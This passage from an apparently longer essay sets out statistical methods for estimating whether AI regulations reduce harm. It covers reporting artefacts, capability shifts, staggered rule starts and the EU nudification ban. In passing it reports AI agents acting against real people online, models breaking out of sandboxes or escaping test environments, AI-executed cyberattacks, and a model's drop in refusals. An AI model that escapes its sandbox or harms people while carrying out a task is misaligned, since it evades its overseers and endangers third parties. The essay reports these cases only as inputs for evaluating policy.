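share after ÷ share before = rate ratio for all records ÷ rate ratio for severe records

In the invented example, a ratio of 0.77 for all records and 0.64 for severe ones would imply that the overall share of harms that were recorded had risen by a factor of 1.2, for example from 50% to 60%. This relies on the strong assumption that the rule changed severe and minor harms by the same proportion. A speed limit for robotaxis might prevent deaths but leave the number of minor bumps unchanged.

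Establishing that AI was involved in a severe event can also be hard. Police reports do not record whether an automated system was driving, so a death may appear in official statistics but be missing from the count of automated-vehicle deaths. Severity labels need checking too. Abraham and colleagues used a severity field from the AI Incident Database that rated national security impact. None of the 75 self-driving incidents had the highest rating, although they included the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes of 2016 and 2018.

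Another option is to look in the same register for events that the rule could not have prevented. If these jump at the start date, the recording has changed. Dividing one count by the other can even remove the problem, because exposure and the recording share appear in both and cancel:

(exposure × harm of type A × share) ÷ (exposure × harm of type B × share) = harm of type A ÷ harm of type B

Jang applies this idea to rear-end crashes with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses how often other drivers run into the automated vehicle as a rough measure of how much it is on the road. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23) between those in which the automated vehicle hit the vehicle in front and those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1.

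The recording share cancels out only if it is the same for both types of crash, and the June 2025 amendment made the shares differ. Companies no longer report minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one, but they still report those in which the automated vehicle does the hitting. The ratio in the raw data would therefore have risen immediately. Jang largely avoids this problem by restricting the analysis to more serious crashes. Even with that restriction, an automated car that brakes abruptly may cause others to run into it, which would make it look safer on this measure. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary.

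### Matching two records of the same events

If two independent sources list individual events, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose a regulator's register contains 60 incidents, the press reports 40, and 24 appear in both. The register contains 24 of the 40 incidents the press reported, or 60%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the true total is 60/0.6, or 100. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in a first catch and counting how many marked animals appear in a second.

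An analyst would repeat the exercise before and after the rule. In the invented example, the register might contain 20 of 40 press-reported incidents before the rule and 24 of 40 afterwards. The rise from 50% to 60% could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is 11 percentage points. Detecting such a rise with 80% power takes about 385 press-reported incidents in each period. The AI Incident Database was recording 13 deepfake incidents a month in 2025, and at that rate it would take about two and a half years on each side of the rule to collect enough.

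Independence is the harder requirement to meet. Under NHTSA's order, a media report counts as notice, so a newspaper story can oblige a company to report a crash. The agency also searches press and police reports for crashes that companies have failed to file. Both practices are sensible, but they make well-publicized crashes appear in both records more often than they would by chance. This extra overlap makes the estimated share of events recorded too high and the estimated number of events missed by both sources too low.

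The two filing studies matched individual events in this way, so their figures are shares of the incidents that the press had already found. Abraham and colleagues compared only monthly totals for California. Matching the state's 793 collision reports to press stories one by one would be tedious, but it would show what share the press recorded each year, which a correlation can't. Combining press databases wouldn't show that share either. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents, 6,129 from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases, but all three depend largely on what journalists choose to cover.

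### One definition for every year

When a rule's thresholds change, an analyst can apply the narrowest version to all years. For the crash order, this means removing older reports of crashes that companies would not have to report today. An analyst cannot apply the broader version instead, because the later files lack the minor crashes that companies stopped reporting in 2025.

Before June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system, so they did not have to judge whether the damage would exceed $1,000. An analyst who applies that threshold to the earlier crashes may have to infer the damage from the description of the crash, which companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. NHTSA also splits the public files by submission date, so a crash in May 2025 can appear in the old file and again, as an update, in the new one. NHTSA supplies an identifier for linking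 reports of the same crash, but warns that it can be missing or wrong.

*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) counted 1,477 crashes of automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025, after removing duplicates and incomplete records. Jang, using the same archive, counted 828 up to December 2024. If both had used the same definition, about 650 crashes would have to fall in the first half of 2025, or 108 a month after an average of 20. It is more likely that they used different criteria for which crashes to include. An analyst who took the earlier years from one count and the later years from the other would find a sharp increase that may not have happened.

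Jang repeats each test under every plausible definition and trusts only the results that hold under all of them. The tests compare the mix of crash types, so they don't require mileage data. Two differences from human drivers held throughout. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The direction of these differences is secure, but the ratios vary by a factor of two or more, depending on definitions that reasonable people could choose differently.

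Language models have made it much less work to apply one definition consistently across a press-based database. Allmendinger and colleagues had a model apply a single written codebook to all their incidents from 2016 to 2026, and on a sample of 100 it agreed closely with a human coder (0.92 on the same scale of agreement as above). They also counted each continuing episode, including any later lawsuit, as one incident. A researcher could similarly apply the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident to earlier events and count how many would have qualified. That would remove the effect of changes in how editors classify events, but not the gaps in press coverage.

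### Putting a range on the recording share

If none of these methods can separate a change in harm from a change in reporting, the analyst can give the recording share a plausible range and carry that uncertainty into the result. On the logarithmic scale, the analyst subtracts the estimated change in recording from the change in the count and adds the two variances.

In the invented example, the rate ratio was 0.77, with a 95% range of 0.53 to 1.11 that accounts only for chance. The table combines this chance variation with different beliefs about recording. The last column assumes unlimited data, so only the uncertainty about recording remains.

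| What the analyst believes about the recording share | Rate ratio for harmful events | 95% range | Range with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not change | 0.77 | 0.53 to 1.11 | 0.77 |
| It rose by a factor of 1.2, probably between 1.0 and 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.42 to 0.96 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| It may have changed by a factor of up to 1.5 either way | 0.77 | 0.44 to 1.33 | 0.51 to 1.15 |

In the second row, even an imprecise audit that found a rise in recording would turn an inconclusive result into fairly good evidence that the rule reduced harm. In the third row, no amount of incident data could show whether the rule helped. A Bayesian model would still produce an interval, but its width would come mainly from the analyst's initial assumption about recording.

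Data on press attention can substitute for an audit, but poorly. In the deepfake model of Abraham and colleagues, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches for "deepfake" is associated with 88% more recorded incidents, after adjusting for the spread of the software. The 95% interval runs from about 15% fewer incidents to four times as many, so both the size and the direction of the correction are uncertain. For the wildlife collisions mentioned earlier, someone has estimated the share that reaches the aviation regulator. A comparable estimate for AI incidents would require checking a sample of companies' internal logs, police files or insurance claims against the register, once before the rule and again afterwards.

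## When AI capabilities change during the comparison

The controlled comparison in the invented example depended on the assumption that whatever pushed the control series 10% above its trend also raised the treated series by 10%. Suppose instead that a new model came out during the year and raised harmful events by 10% in the control series but 25% in the treated one. Without the rule, the treated series would have reached 71 recorded incidents a month (57 × 1.25), not 63. The database has 48, so the rate ratio is 0.67, or 0.56 after correcting for a 20% rise in the recording share. The rule therefore cut harm by 44%, but an analyst who assumed a 10% rise in both series would report the earlier ratio of 0.64, a cut of 36%.

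The same error can make a useless rule look harmful. If the rule had no effect and recording did not change, the database would gain 71 incidents a month, compared with the 63 predicted from the control series. The rule would seem to have raised incidents by 14%.

A new model can distort the comparison in five ways. It can change the amount of harm per use, increase use, make new kinds of harm possible, change what the rule covers, or be the reason the rule was adopted.

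### When a control removes the shift

A simple model shows what a control has to do:

log harm_it = a_i + λ_i·C_t + β·Rule_it

- harm_it is the number of harmful events in series i in month t.
- a_i is the usual level of that series.
- C_t is the capability of the AI systems available in month t, which is the same for every series.
- λ_i is the sensitivity of series i, meaning how strongly its harms respond to capability.
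- Rule_it is 1 where and when the rule applies and 0 otherwise, and e^β is the rule's true rate ratio.

Let ΔC be the change in capability between the periods before and after the rule. The treated series changes by λ_T·ΔC + β and the control by λ_C·ΔC. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second from the first:

estimate = β + (λ_T − λ_C)·ΔC

The control removes the capability shift only if λ_T equals λ_C or capability did not change. In the example, setting ΔC to 1 makes λ_T = log(1.25) = 0.223 and λ_C = log(1.10) = 0.095. The difference of 0.128 stays in the estimate and multiplies the rate ratio by 1.14. Collecting more incidents narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this bias.

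Steady progress causes less error in a controlled interrupted time series. If capability C_t rises along a straight line, each series' own trend already includes its response, so only a departure from that line causes error. When C_t departs from it, both designs still need equal sensitivities.

Two series can respond very differently to the same change in AI capabilities. Emberson (2026) reports in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding such flaws. But Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The comparison is imperfect because the first poll came after Mythos, and because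 a disclosed flaw often reflects successful defence. Still, an analyst who used one of these series as a control for the other could be wrong by a factor of three.

Some harms may fall as models improve. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share caused deliberately has risen. These are shares of a growing total, so the number of failures may not have fallen. But if a new model raised deliberate misuse by 25% and cut accidental failures by 10%, using the failures as the control for misuse would overstate the rate ratio by 39% (1.25/0.90).

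### More use, new harms and moving thresholds

Unmeasured growth in use causes the same kind of error. If use doubles where the rule applies and rises by half elsewhere, the comparison is off by a factor of 1.33, regardless of the rule's effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. The same issue gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. A person with fifty agents counts as one user, so the number of users is becoming a worse measure of exposure.

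If a kind of harm is new when a rule begins, there is no earlier trend to project. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset of reported cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did, records whether AI carried out part of the attack or only assisted a person. AI carried out part of the attack in none of the 27 cases reported for 2024, 13 of the 80 for 2025 and 79 of the 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. If a rule against such attacks had begun in January 2026, there would be only one earlier year with any cases, and the attacks would seem to have increased sixfold under the rule. Part of that rise may come from closer attention, because the dataset counts only attacks that someone wrote up.

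In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a new kind of harm in its own tests: agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. An analyst can get a longer history by counting a broader category, such as all intrusions into hospital networks, but a rule aimed at AI agents might hardly change that total.

A rule with a capability threshold covers more models as the technology improves. Suppose a rule had applied since 2023 to every model that scores at least as high as the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. In Epoch AI's published table, GPT-4 was the only such model at the end of 2023. A year later there were 25, counting separate versions. Incidents involving covered models would have risen even if the harm per model had stayed the same.

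Fixing the treated group at the start date prevents this but creates another problem over a longer period. In this example, the group would still consist of GPT-4 alone long after most users had left it. The count would fall towards zero, and the rule would appear highly successful.

### Rules that follow a breakthrough

Governments respond to new capabilities as well as to scandals. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a hacking test on a simulated company network. By the next day, the National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This was only advice, but such a result could easily lead to a rule.

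The error then tends to be the opposite of the one caused by regression to the mean, because a new capability does not fall back as a chance peak does. People may spend months learning what a model can do, so harm keeps rising after the rule starts and the rule looks ineffective or even harmful.

A long, stable series from before the rule does little to separate the rule's effect from that of a shift in AI capabilities. Because both changes are recent, a test of pre-rule trends would not detect the problem.

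### How often the frontier moves

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Thirteen models set a record on release between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, on average one every 53 days. The longest gap between records was 104 days, whereas GPT-4 had held the record for almost a year.

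Some of the 13 records beat the previous best by less than half a point, so not every record is a capability shift. Seven were gains of at least two points, and these came 82 days apart on average.

Progress then seems to have sped up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it was released on 9 November. The previous high was 169, and the record in June was 162. Epoch's earlier trend, extended to November, gives 168, and the upper end of its 90% prediction range is about 174. Bogaart and colleagues call the result just one data point.

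Other measures also show fast growth, but at different rates. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) found that this time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over its whole series. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit as of October 2026 as 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. That interval corresponds to growth by a factor of 5 to 11 per year.

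Estimates of how fast AI hacking capabilities are growing have changed within months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. The first estimate implies slightly less than a threefold increase in a year, and the second implies nearly a sixfold increase.

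AISI's practical tests show how abrupt a shift can be. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test, a company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The institute says that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke in.

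AISI ran that test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so it does not measure what the public can do with them. In the sensitivity model, C_t should stand for the capability people can use, which depends on safeguards, price and access as well as skill.

The reporting rules now in force all took effect close to a record-setting release. GPT-5 came out five days after Article 55 of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro came out three weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out a month after the US federal requirement did. Because a new record is set every 53 days, such coincidences are normal.

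### Shorter windows

A shorter comparison period includes fewer AI releases but also fewer incidents, which makes a reduction harder to detect. The table shows the smallest reduction that a simple before-and-after test would detect four times out of five, assuming 40 incidents a month, no trend and only chance variation.

| Months on each side of the rule | Incidents expected in each period | Record-setting releases, on average | Smallest detectable reduction |
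|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 80 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 120 | 3 | 33% |
| 6 | 240 | 7 | 24% |
| 12 | 480 | 14 | 17% |

An analyst looking for a 16% reduction needs more than a year of data on each side of the rule change, and at the recent pace more than a dozen AI capability records would be set in that time. Between September 2024 and June 2026, even a window of just three months on each side always included at least one new record.

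Short windows have two further weaknesses. A model can affect harm long after its release, as users write guides and build tools around it, so capabilities may shift even in a period with no new releases. Short windows also suit only rules that work immediately. If companies take six months to comply, a two-month comparison would miss almost all of the rule's effect.

### Dating the deepfake break

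Abraham and colleagues tried to find a capability shift in the incident record itself. In their adjusted deepfake series, an algorithm that looks for lasting changes detected that incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months of data. They link this rise to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion.

They count stars, the bookmarks with which users show interest, to measure the popularity of the eight GitHub projects that stand in for exposure. To allow for tools going out of date, each star loses half its weight every 24 months:

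weight of a star that is k months old = 0.5^(k/24)

A two-year-old star therefore counts as half a star, but it would count as one-sixteenth if the half-life were six months. Neither half-life is based on data about how long people keep using such software. The star count also excludes people who use a ready-made app or website. Two of the eight projects clone voices, not faces.

The date of the break depends on these choices and on how readily the algorithm accepts an additional break.

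| Version of the analysis | Start of the higher level |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, 24-month half-life | March 2022 |
| Sensitivity check, 24-month half-life | September 2021 |
| Sensitivity check, 12-month or 6-month half-life | February 2022 |
| Main analysis, with more breaks allowed | January 2023 |

The sensitivity check at 24 months uses the same half-life as the main analysis but puts the break six months earlier. Deepfake incidents ended up at a higher level in every version, and Abraham and colleagues are right to call that finding robust, but the candidate dates for the break span 16 months.

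There are other reasons to doubt the March 2022 break. The database recorded only about ten deepfake incidents between October 2021 and December 2022, so the algorithm had very little data. In their list of tools, Abraham and colleagues describe Roop as the one that set off the viral growth of 2023, which makes it an unlikely cause of a break the year before. They also used a setting for the irregularity of the counts that fit the data less well than another they tried, because the better-fitting one left too little variation for the algorithm to find breaks. They report that the overall pattern holds under either setting.

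This uncertainty matters when judging a rule's effect. China's regulation on synthetic media took effect on 10 January 2023, the same month as the break in the last version in the table. An analyst who compared the months before and after that date might attribute to the regulation a change that the new tools caused.

The exposure measure can also make a rule appear to have worked. With more breaks allowed, the adjusted series falls back almost to its long-run average in February 2025, when the EU AI Act's first prohibitions took effect. The number of incidents roughly doubled, from 6.7 to 13.2 a month, but the adjusted figure fell because the projects' stars had multiplied. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

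### Adding a capability index to the regression

The most direct remedy is to put a measured C_t into the regression and estimate a separate λ for each series. But progress on the best available index has been nearly linear. None of the 13 record-setting models was more than about 2.2 points from Epoch's straight line, roughly the margin of error on a single score. If the regression already contains a time trend, almost no variation in C_t is left from which to estimate the response to capability.

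Claude Fable 5.2, at about six points above the line, is a larger departure and could in principle help. But because it is a single event, we cannot separate the model's effect from that of anything else that happened in November 2026.

The index must also measure the capability relevant to the harm. Epoch's table covers general-purpose models and omits Wan, the video model behind most of the deepfake videos that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan. Even a relevant index has no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 155 may not add as much capability for fraud as a rise from 160 to 165, though the regression assumes it does.

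Capability measures can fail just when capabilities shift. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because too few of its tasks are hard enough. It lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without an estimate. Epoch's index has no such ceiling, but a change of method in November moved scores by about one point on average, which equals nearly four weeks of progress at the usual rate. An analyst who joined old scores to new ones would add a small false step to the covariate.

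### Learning from earlier launches

The analyst can also look at how the two series changed when earlier models came out. If each past launch raised the treated series by 14% more than the control, the analyst could subtract that difference from the estimate for the rule.

Estimating so small a difference takes a great deal of data. Suppose each series has 40 incidents a month, and the analyst compares the three months before a launch with the three months after it. Each period contains 120 incidents, so the gap between the two changes has this standard error:

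standard error = √(4/120) = 0.18

Detecting the quantity of interest, 0.128, four times out of five requires a standard error of at most 0.046, which means averaging over 16 launches. Sixteen six-month windows that don't overlap would span eight years, but reasoning models have existed for just over two. Shorter windows would make room for more launches, but each window would contain fewer incidents.

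Earlier launches may also be a poor guide to the next. An agent that can break into a network on its own may change harm in ways that better chatbots never did. A launch can also change which requests a model blocks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before, which would mean the model mainly stopped refusing harmless requests. If some of the newly allowed requests were harmful, incidents after the launch would reflect the change in blocking as well as the change in capability.

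The same launches can also serve as placebo dates. The analyst reruns the whole analysis as if the rule had begun at each past launch, then checks whether the estimate for the real date stands out. With 13 launches, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 14, or about 0.07, so the test cannot reach significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Many of the windows also overlap, so the placebo estimates are not independent. They are still useful for showing how large a gap can appear without a rule. If launches with no rule nearby often produce gaps of 20%, a gap of 16% after a rule is weak evidence that the rule had an effect.

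### Letting several series reveal the shift

A factor model does not need an index. It treats C_t as an unknown that many series share, estimates it from their common movements, and works out each series' sensitivity from the months before the rule. A synthetic control does something similar without estimating C_t. It removes the shift if the weighted average of the donors' sensitivities equals that of the treated series:

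w_1·λ_1 + w_2·λ_2 + … + w_n·λ_n = λ_T

Suppose the new model multiplies harms by 1.10 in one donor series and by 1.35 in another. Neither is a good control on its own for a treated series with a factor of 1.25, but weighting the first at 38% and the second at 62% gives an average sensitivity of 0.223, which matches the treated series' ln(1.25). As with growth rates, no weights would work if every donor had a factor below 1.25.

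Those weights can be estimated only if capability jumped in similar ways before the rule and the series had enough incidents to show how each responded. A new kind of ability amounts to a new factor, C2_t, with its own sensitivities. Series that responded alike to better image quality may respond differently to agents that act on their own, and data from the earlier months would not show this. Factor models therefore work best for shifts that resemble past ones. Pooling results for several rules would not help if the same new model affected all of them.

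### Bounding the difference in sensitivity

An analyst who cannot estimate the sensitivities can calculate how much they would have to differ to change the conclusion. Like the limits on diverging trends described earlier, this replaces a yes-or-no assumption with a range. If the new model raised treated harms by a factor of r relative to control harms, the corrected rate ratio is the original ratio divided by r.

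In the invented example, the estimate after correcting for recording was 0.64. Setting r at 1.25/1.10, or 1.14, gives 0.56.

| What the analyst believes about r | Rate ratio for harmful events |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 (equal sensitivity) | 0.64 |
| 1.14 | 0.56 |
| 1.50 | 0.43 |

The new model could explain the whole reduction only if r were 0.64, meaning that it lowered treated harms by 36% relative to the control. That is hard to believe of a model that makes the harm easier to cause. As far as the new model is concerned, the conclusion that the rule helped is fairly secure, but the size of its effect is still uncertain.

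Chance is a greater threat here. The 95% range for the estimate of 0.64 was 0.42 to 0.96, so a value of r just below 0.96 is enough to bring the upper end to 1. If the analyst estimates r at 1.14, with a probable range of 0.90 to 1.44, the rate ratio becomes 0.56, with a range of 0.35 to 0.90. The uncertainty about r widens the range on the logarithmic scale by only about 15%, because the incident counts were already noisy. With ten times as many incidents, it would widen the range by a much larger percentage.

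The range for r needs to be justified independently of the result. The justification could come from past launches, expert judgement about the two harms, or an experiment on how much a new model helps people commit each of them. A supporter and an opponent of a rule might agree on a range in advance even if they would not agree on a single number.

### When the rule works by holding a model back

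All these corrections assume that the rule does not affect capability, but release rules are often meant to affect it. Suppose the rule keeps the new model out of the treated country, where the model would have multiplied harms by 1.25. Recorded incidents then stay on their trend at 57 a month instead of rising to 71, and the rule's rate ratio is 0.80.

Now suppose the analyst adjusts for the capability of the models released in each country. Measured capability did not rise in the treated country, so the expected count there stays at 57 and the estimated effect is zero. The adjustment has removed the rule's effect from the estimate, because the rule worked by keeping capability from rising. Capability is a mediator here, meaning that the rule changes it and it in turn changes recorded harms. A confounder also affects the outcome, but it does not result from the rule.

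Exposure can also be a mediator, because a rule can reduce harm by reducing how much a system is used. Cruise's collisions fell in 2023 because the company stopped driving, and a rate per mile would not have shown most of that benefit.

For a release rule, the analyst should use a measure of capability that the rule cannot change. If the rule applies in one country, the score of the best model available anywhere in the world may work. It doesn't work when the rule binds the leading developers, because a delayed release in California or London could lower the world's best score. Projecting the capability index forward from its trend before the rule avoids this problem but misses any later change in the pace of progress. If the rule only requires reporting, adjusting for the capability of released models is reasonable unless the duty to report makes companies postpone releases.

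A release rule may also delay a capability without preventing its spread. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored about as well on cybersecurity in October 2026 as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. A rule that held back one company's model might therefore prevent harm for only about half a year. If it kept recorded incidents at 57 a month instead of 71 for six months, it would have prevented about 86 incidents. Comparing the starting month with the same month a year later would show no effect.

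### Effects too large for a new model to explain

The objection that AI changes too fast is much weaker when an effect is large, abrupt and confined to one product. The sexualised share of Grok's images on X fell by at least four-fifths in under two weeks, which is less time than passed between any two of the 13 record-setting releases. It would take about 13 shifts of the size in the invented example, all lowering harm, to produce such a fall (log(0.19)/−0.128 ≈ 13), and a better image model would probably raise harm.

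The effect of Cruise's suspension was also clear in the official collision reports. In both cases the date was known to within days, the product had one owner who could change it overnight, and the series was dense enough to show the change at once. Analysts can look for the same conditions when a company withdraws a feature or a regulator revokes a permit. Under these conditions, a capability shift is among the least likely explanations, though a fading craze could still produce a similar change and users could still move to another product.

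A modest effect that builds up over a year has no such protection. Two shifts as large as the one in the example would more than cancel a 16% reduction, and at the recent pace, about seven record-setting releases occur each year.

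## Rules designed so that their effects can be measured

Much of the data missing from evaluations of AI rules would exist if lawmakers had decided how to measure each rule's effects before it began. Some of it cannot be recovered later, such as the incidents that companies failed to record in the year before a reporting duty. And once a law applies everywhere, there is no unaffected group to compare with.

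### Data to collect from the start

A reporting rule can require companies to report monthly usage, such as the number of users, requests or hours worked by AI agents, alongside incidents. Companies could probably get earlier figures from their billing and server records, so a rule that starts in January could also cover the previous two years. These figures would supply the exposure term that most AI incident series lack. One measure of usage is not enough, because a company could halve its incident rate per request by splitting every task into two requests.

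A change of definition disrupts the data less if companies report under both the old and new definitions for a few months. Suppose 510 of the 600 crashes reported in six months also meet a new, narrower definition. The new count is then 85% of the old one, with a 95% interval of 82% to 88%. If the regulator switched definitions without an overlap, and companies reported 600 crashes in the six months before and 510 in the six months after, the interval would be 76% to 96%, and the drop might also reflect a real change in crashes. NHTSA could use such an overlap when it turns its crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation.

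A rule can also provide for random audits of companies' internal logs, which would show whether the recording share had changed. But logs contain only what a company noticed. Of the 480 incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, the organisation's own monitoring detected 24. Their press-based sample probably understates how often companies detect incidents, because those that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom become news.

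An auditor therefore needs other sources, such as customer complaints. Wei and Heim report that in American aviation, at least ten systems besides the main one contribute to the record of aircraft collisions with wildlife. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%.

A threshold can create a comparison group if many similar companies lie close to it. Suppose a duty applies to companies with more than a million users. Companies with 1.1 million and 0.9 million users probably differ little in other ways, so a jump in incident rates at the threshold is evidence of an effect. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity. It fails if companies keep their user numbers just below the line, which lawmakers can prevent by using figures from before they announced the rule. The comparison also requires companies below the line to report incidents, even if the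 rest of the rule does not apply to them. The design is of little use for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

Before seeing any results, whoever evaluates the rule should publish an analysis plan that names the outcome, the control series, the dates, the statistical model and the result that would count against the rule. Otherwise, an analyst could pick whichever of the three deepfake forecasts described earlier gave the preferred answer. A plan prevents this, but it doesn't improve a poor control series.

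### Random start dates

Lawmakers could also draw lots to decide who comes under a rule first. For example, 14 of the EU's 27 countries might start in January and the other 13 in July. The later group would serve as the control for the six months in between.

A lottery makes the start date independent of the scandal or breakthrough that prompted the rule. A new model may still raise harm more in one group than in the other, but only by chance, which the confidence interval accounts for.

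The analyst can also test the result by recalculating the estimate for the other ways the draw could have turned out. There are about 20 million ways to choose 13 countries from 27. With six frontier developers, three in each group, there are only 20 possible draws, so even the most extreme result would have a p-value of 0.05.

Random dates do not prevent spillover from the January group to the July group, and they do not remove the need for audits.

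### Releasing a product to random accounts

To test a release rule, the company can give a new feature to a random tenth of its accounts, then to half, then to everyone, and compare harmful events from accounts with and without the feature. The difference is an estimate of how much harm a rule would prevent by holding the feature back. If the rule requires a safeguard instead, the company can randomise which accounts get it.

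This method can reach larger sample sizes than incident databases can. By the calculation used earlier, detecting a 30% difference takes about 150 events in the group with the higher rate. If one account in 10,000 causes a harmful event each month, 1.5 million accounts per group would be enough to detect that difference within a month. If the rate is one in 10 million, each group would need 1.5 billion accounts.

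Account-level comparisons miss harms that depend on how many people have the feature. A video generator might weaken public trust in genuine footage, which would affect people without access as much as those with it. Randomising by region can capture some of these effects, but it leaves far fewer units to compare, and some users disguise their location. With either method, people who lack the feature may use a rival product, so the company's own data would overstate the harm that a delay prevents. A company cannot stage access to a model once anyone can download it.

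### What current rules contain

Current AI rules partly include these features, but mostly for reasons other than measuring the rules' effects. The EU entries below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act.

| Feature | Nearest current provision | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure figures | California's annual mileage reports for self-driving tests | The EU and SB 53 duties have no equivalent |
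| Overlapping definitions | None in the rules discussed here | |
| Staggered start | EU high-risk rules begin in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products | The groups differ by type of use, and nobody assigned them at random |
| Similar systems on either side of a line | High-risk systems already on the EU market are exempt unless their design changes significantly | Exempt systems do not have to report incidents either |
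| Audits | The EU's AI Office can order certain companies to keep data and can appoint outside auditors | A power to investigate is not a random sample |
| Analysis plan | The EU must keep its list of banned practices under review | No outcome or method fixed in advance |

The exemption for existing high-risk systems nearly makes it possible to measure the rules' effect. Systems released just before and just after December 2027 should be similar, unless companies rush products out to escape the rules. If the EU asked providers of exempt systems to report incidents too, it would have a control group. The EU also has a year to collect voluntary reports as a baseline.

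Proposals for better reporting focus on learning from individual incidents. In a brief with seven recommendations, GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must preserve, identifying more reliably which AI agent did what, and piloting legal protection for companies that report early. The first two would make audits easier, and a pilot could assign the protection at random. The recommendations do not include exposure figures or staggered start dates.

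### Objections to built-in evaluation

Measuring a rule's effects need not delay the rule, because most laws already have a gap between adoption and application. On 24 July 2026, the EU published its ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude pictures. The ban began to apply on 2 December, and an evaluator could have spent the four months in between testing which apps worked in which countries.

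The cost objection is stronger for audits than for usage figures, which companies mostly have already. A regulator can keep audits affordable by sampling, and might reserve them for rules it could still change in response to the results.

Companies reasonably worry that reports will reveal security flaws or trade secrets. Monthly totals by type of harm would be enough for most of the analyses described here. But when only six companies report, a total of one may identify the company. The regulator could then publish quarterly totals and let outside analysts work with the full data on its premises.

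Companies can also learn from a published plan which numbers to improve. A chatbot maker could block the exact requests that an evaluator tests but not similar ones. To guard against this, evaluators usually publish the method but keep the audit sample secret, and use several outcomes that are hard to manipulate at the same time.

The most serious objection is ethical. In the invented example, the rule cuts recorded incidents from 57 a month to 48. Delaying it for half the population for six months would allow about 27 additional recorded incidents, and more that nobody records. Such a delay is hard to justify when the harm is sexual abuse and lawmakers already believe the rule works. It is easier to justify when they doubt the rule, or when the authority can't act everywhere at once. If inspectors have to visit some companies before others anyway, a random order leaves no more people unprotected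 than any other order. Staged product launches are even easier to justify, since the people who wait are also spared the new risk.

Randomly delaying a rule meant to prevent rare catastrophes would be indefensible. The delay could allow enormous harm, and researchers would learn almost nothing from it because such events are too rare to compare. Lawmakers have to adopt these rules on other grounds, but they can still measure intermediate results, such as near misses or how often a model escapes a test environment.

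### What the nudification ban covers

The European Union's text bans providers from supplying an AI system whose purpose is to make intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans them from supplying a system that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification. Parallel provisions cover child sexual abuse material.

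The text also bans using a system for these purposes. But a clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the Act's obligations for users. The ban therefore works mainly by restricting supply, though other laws may still apply to these people.

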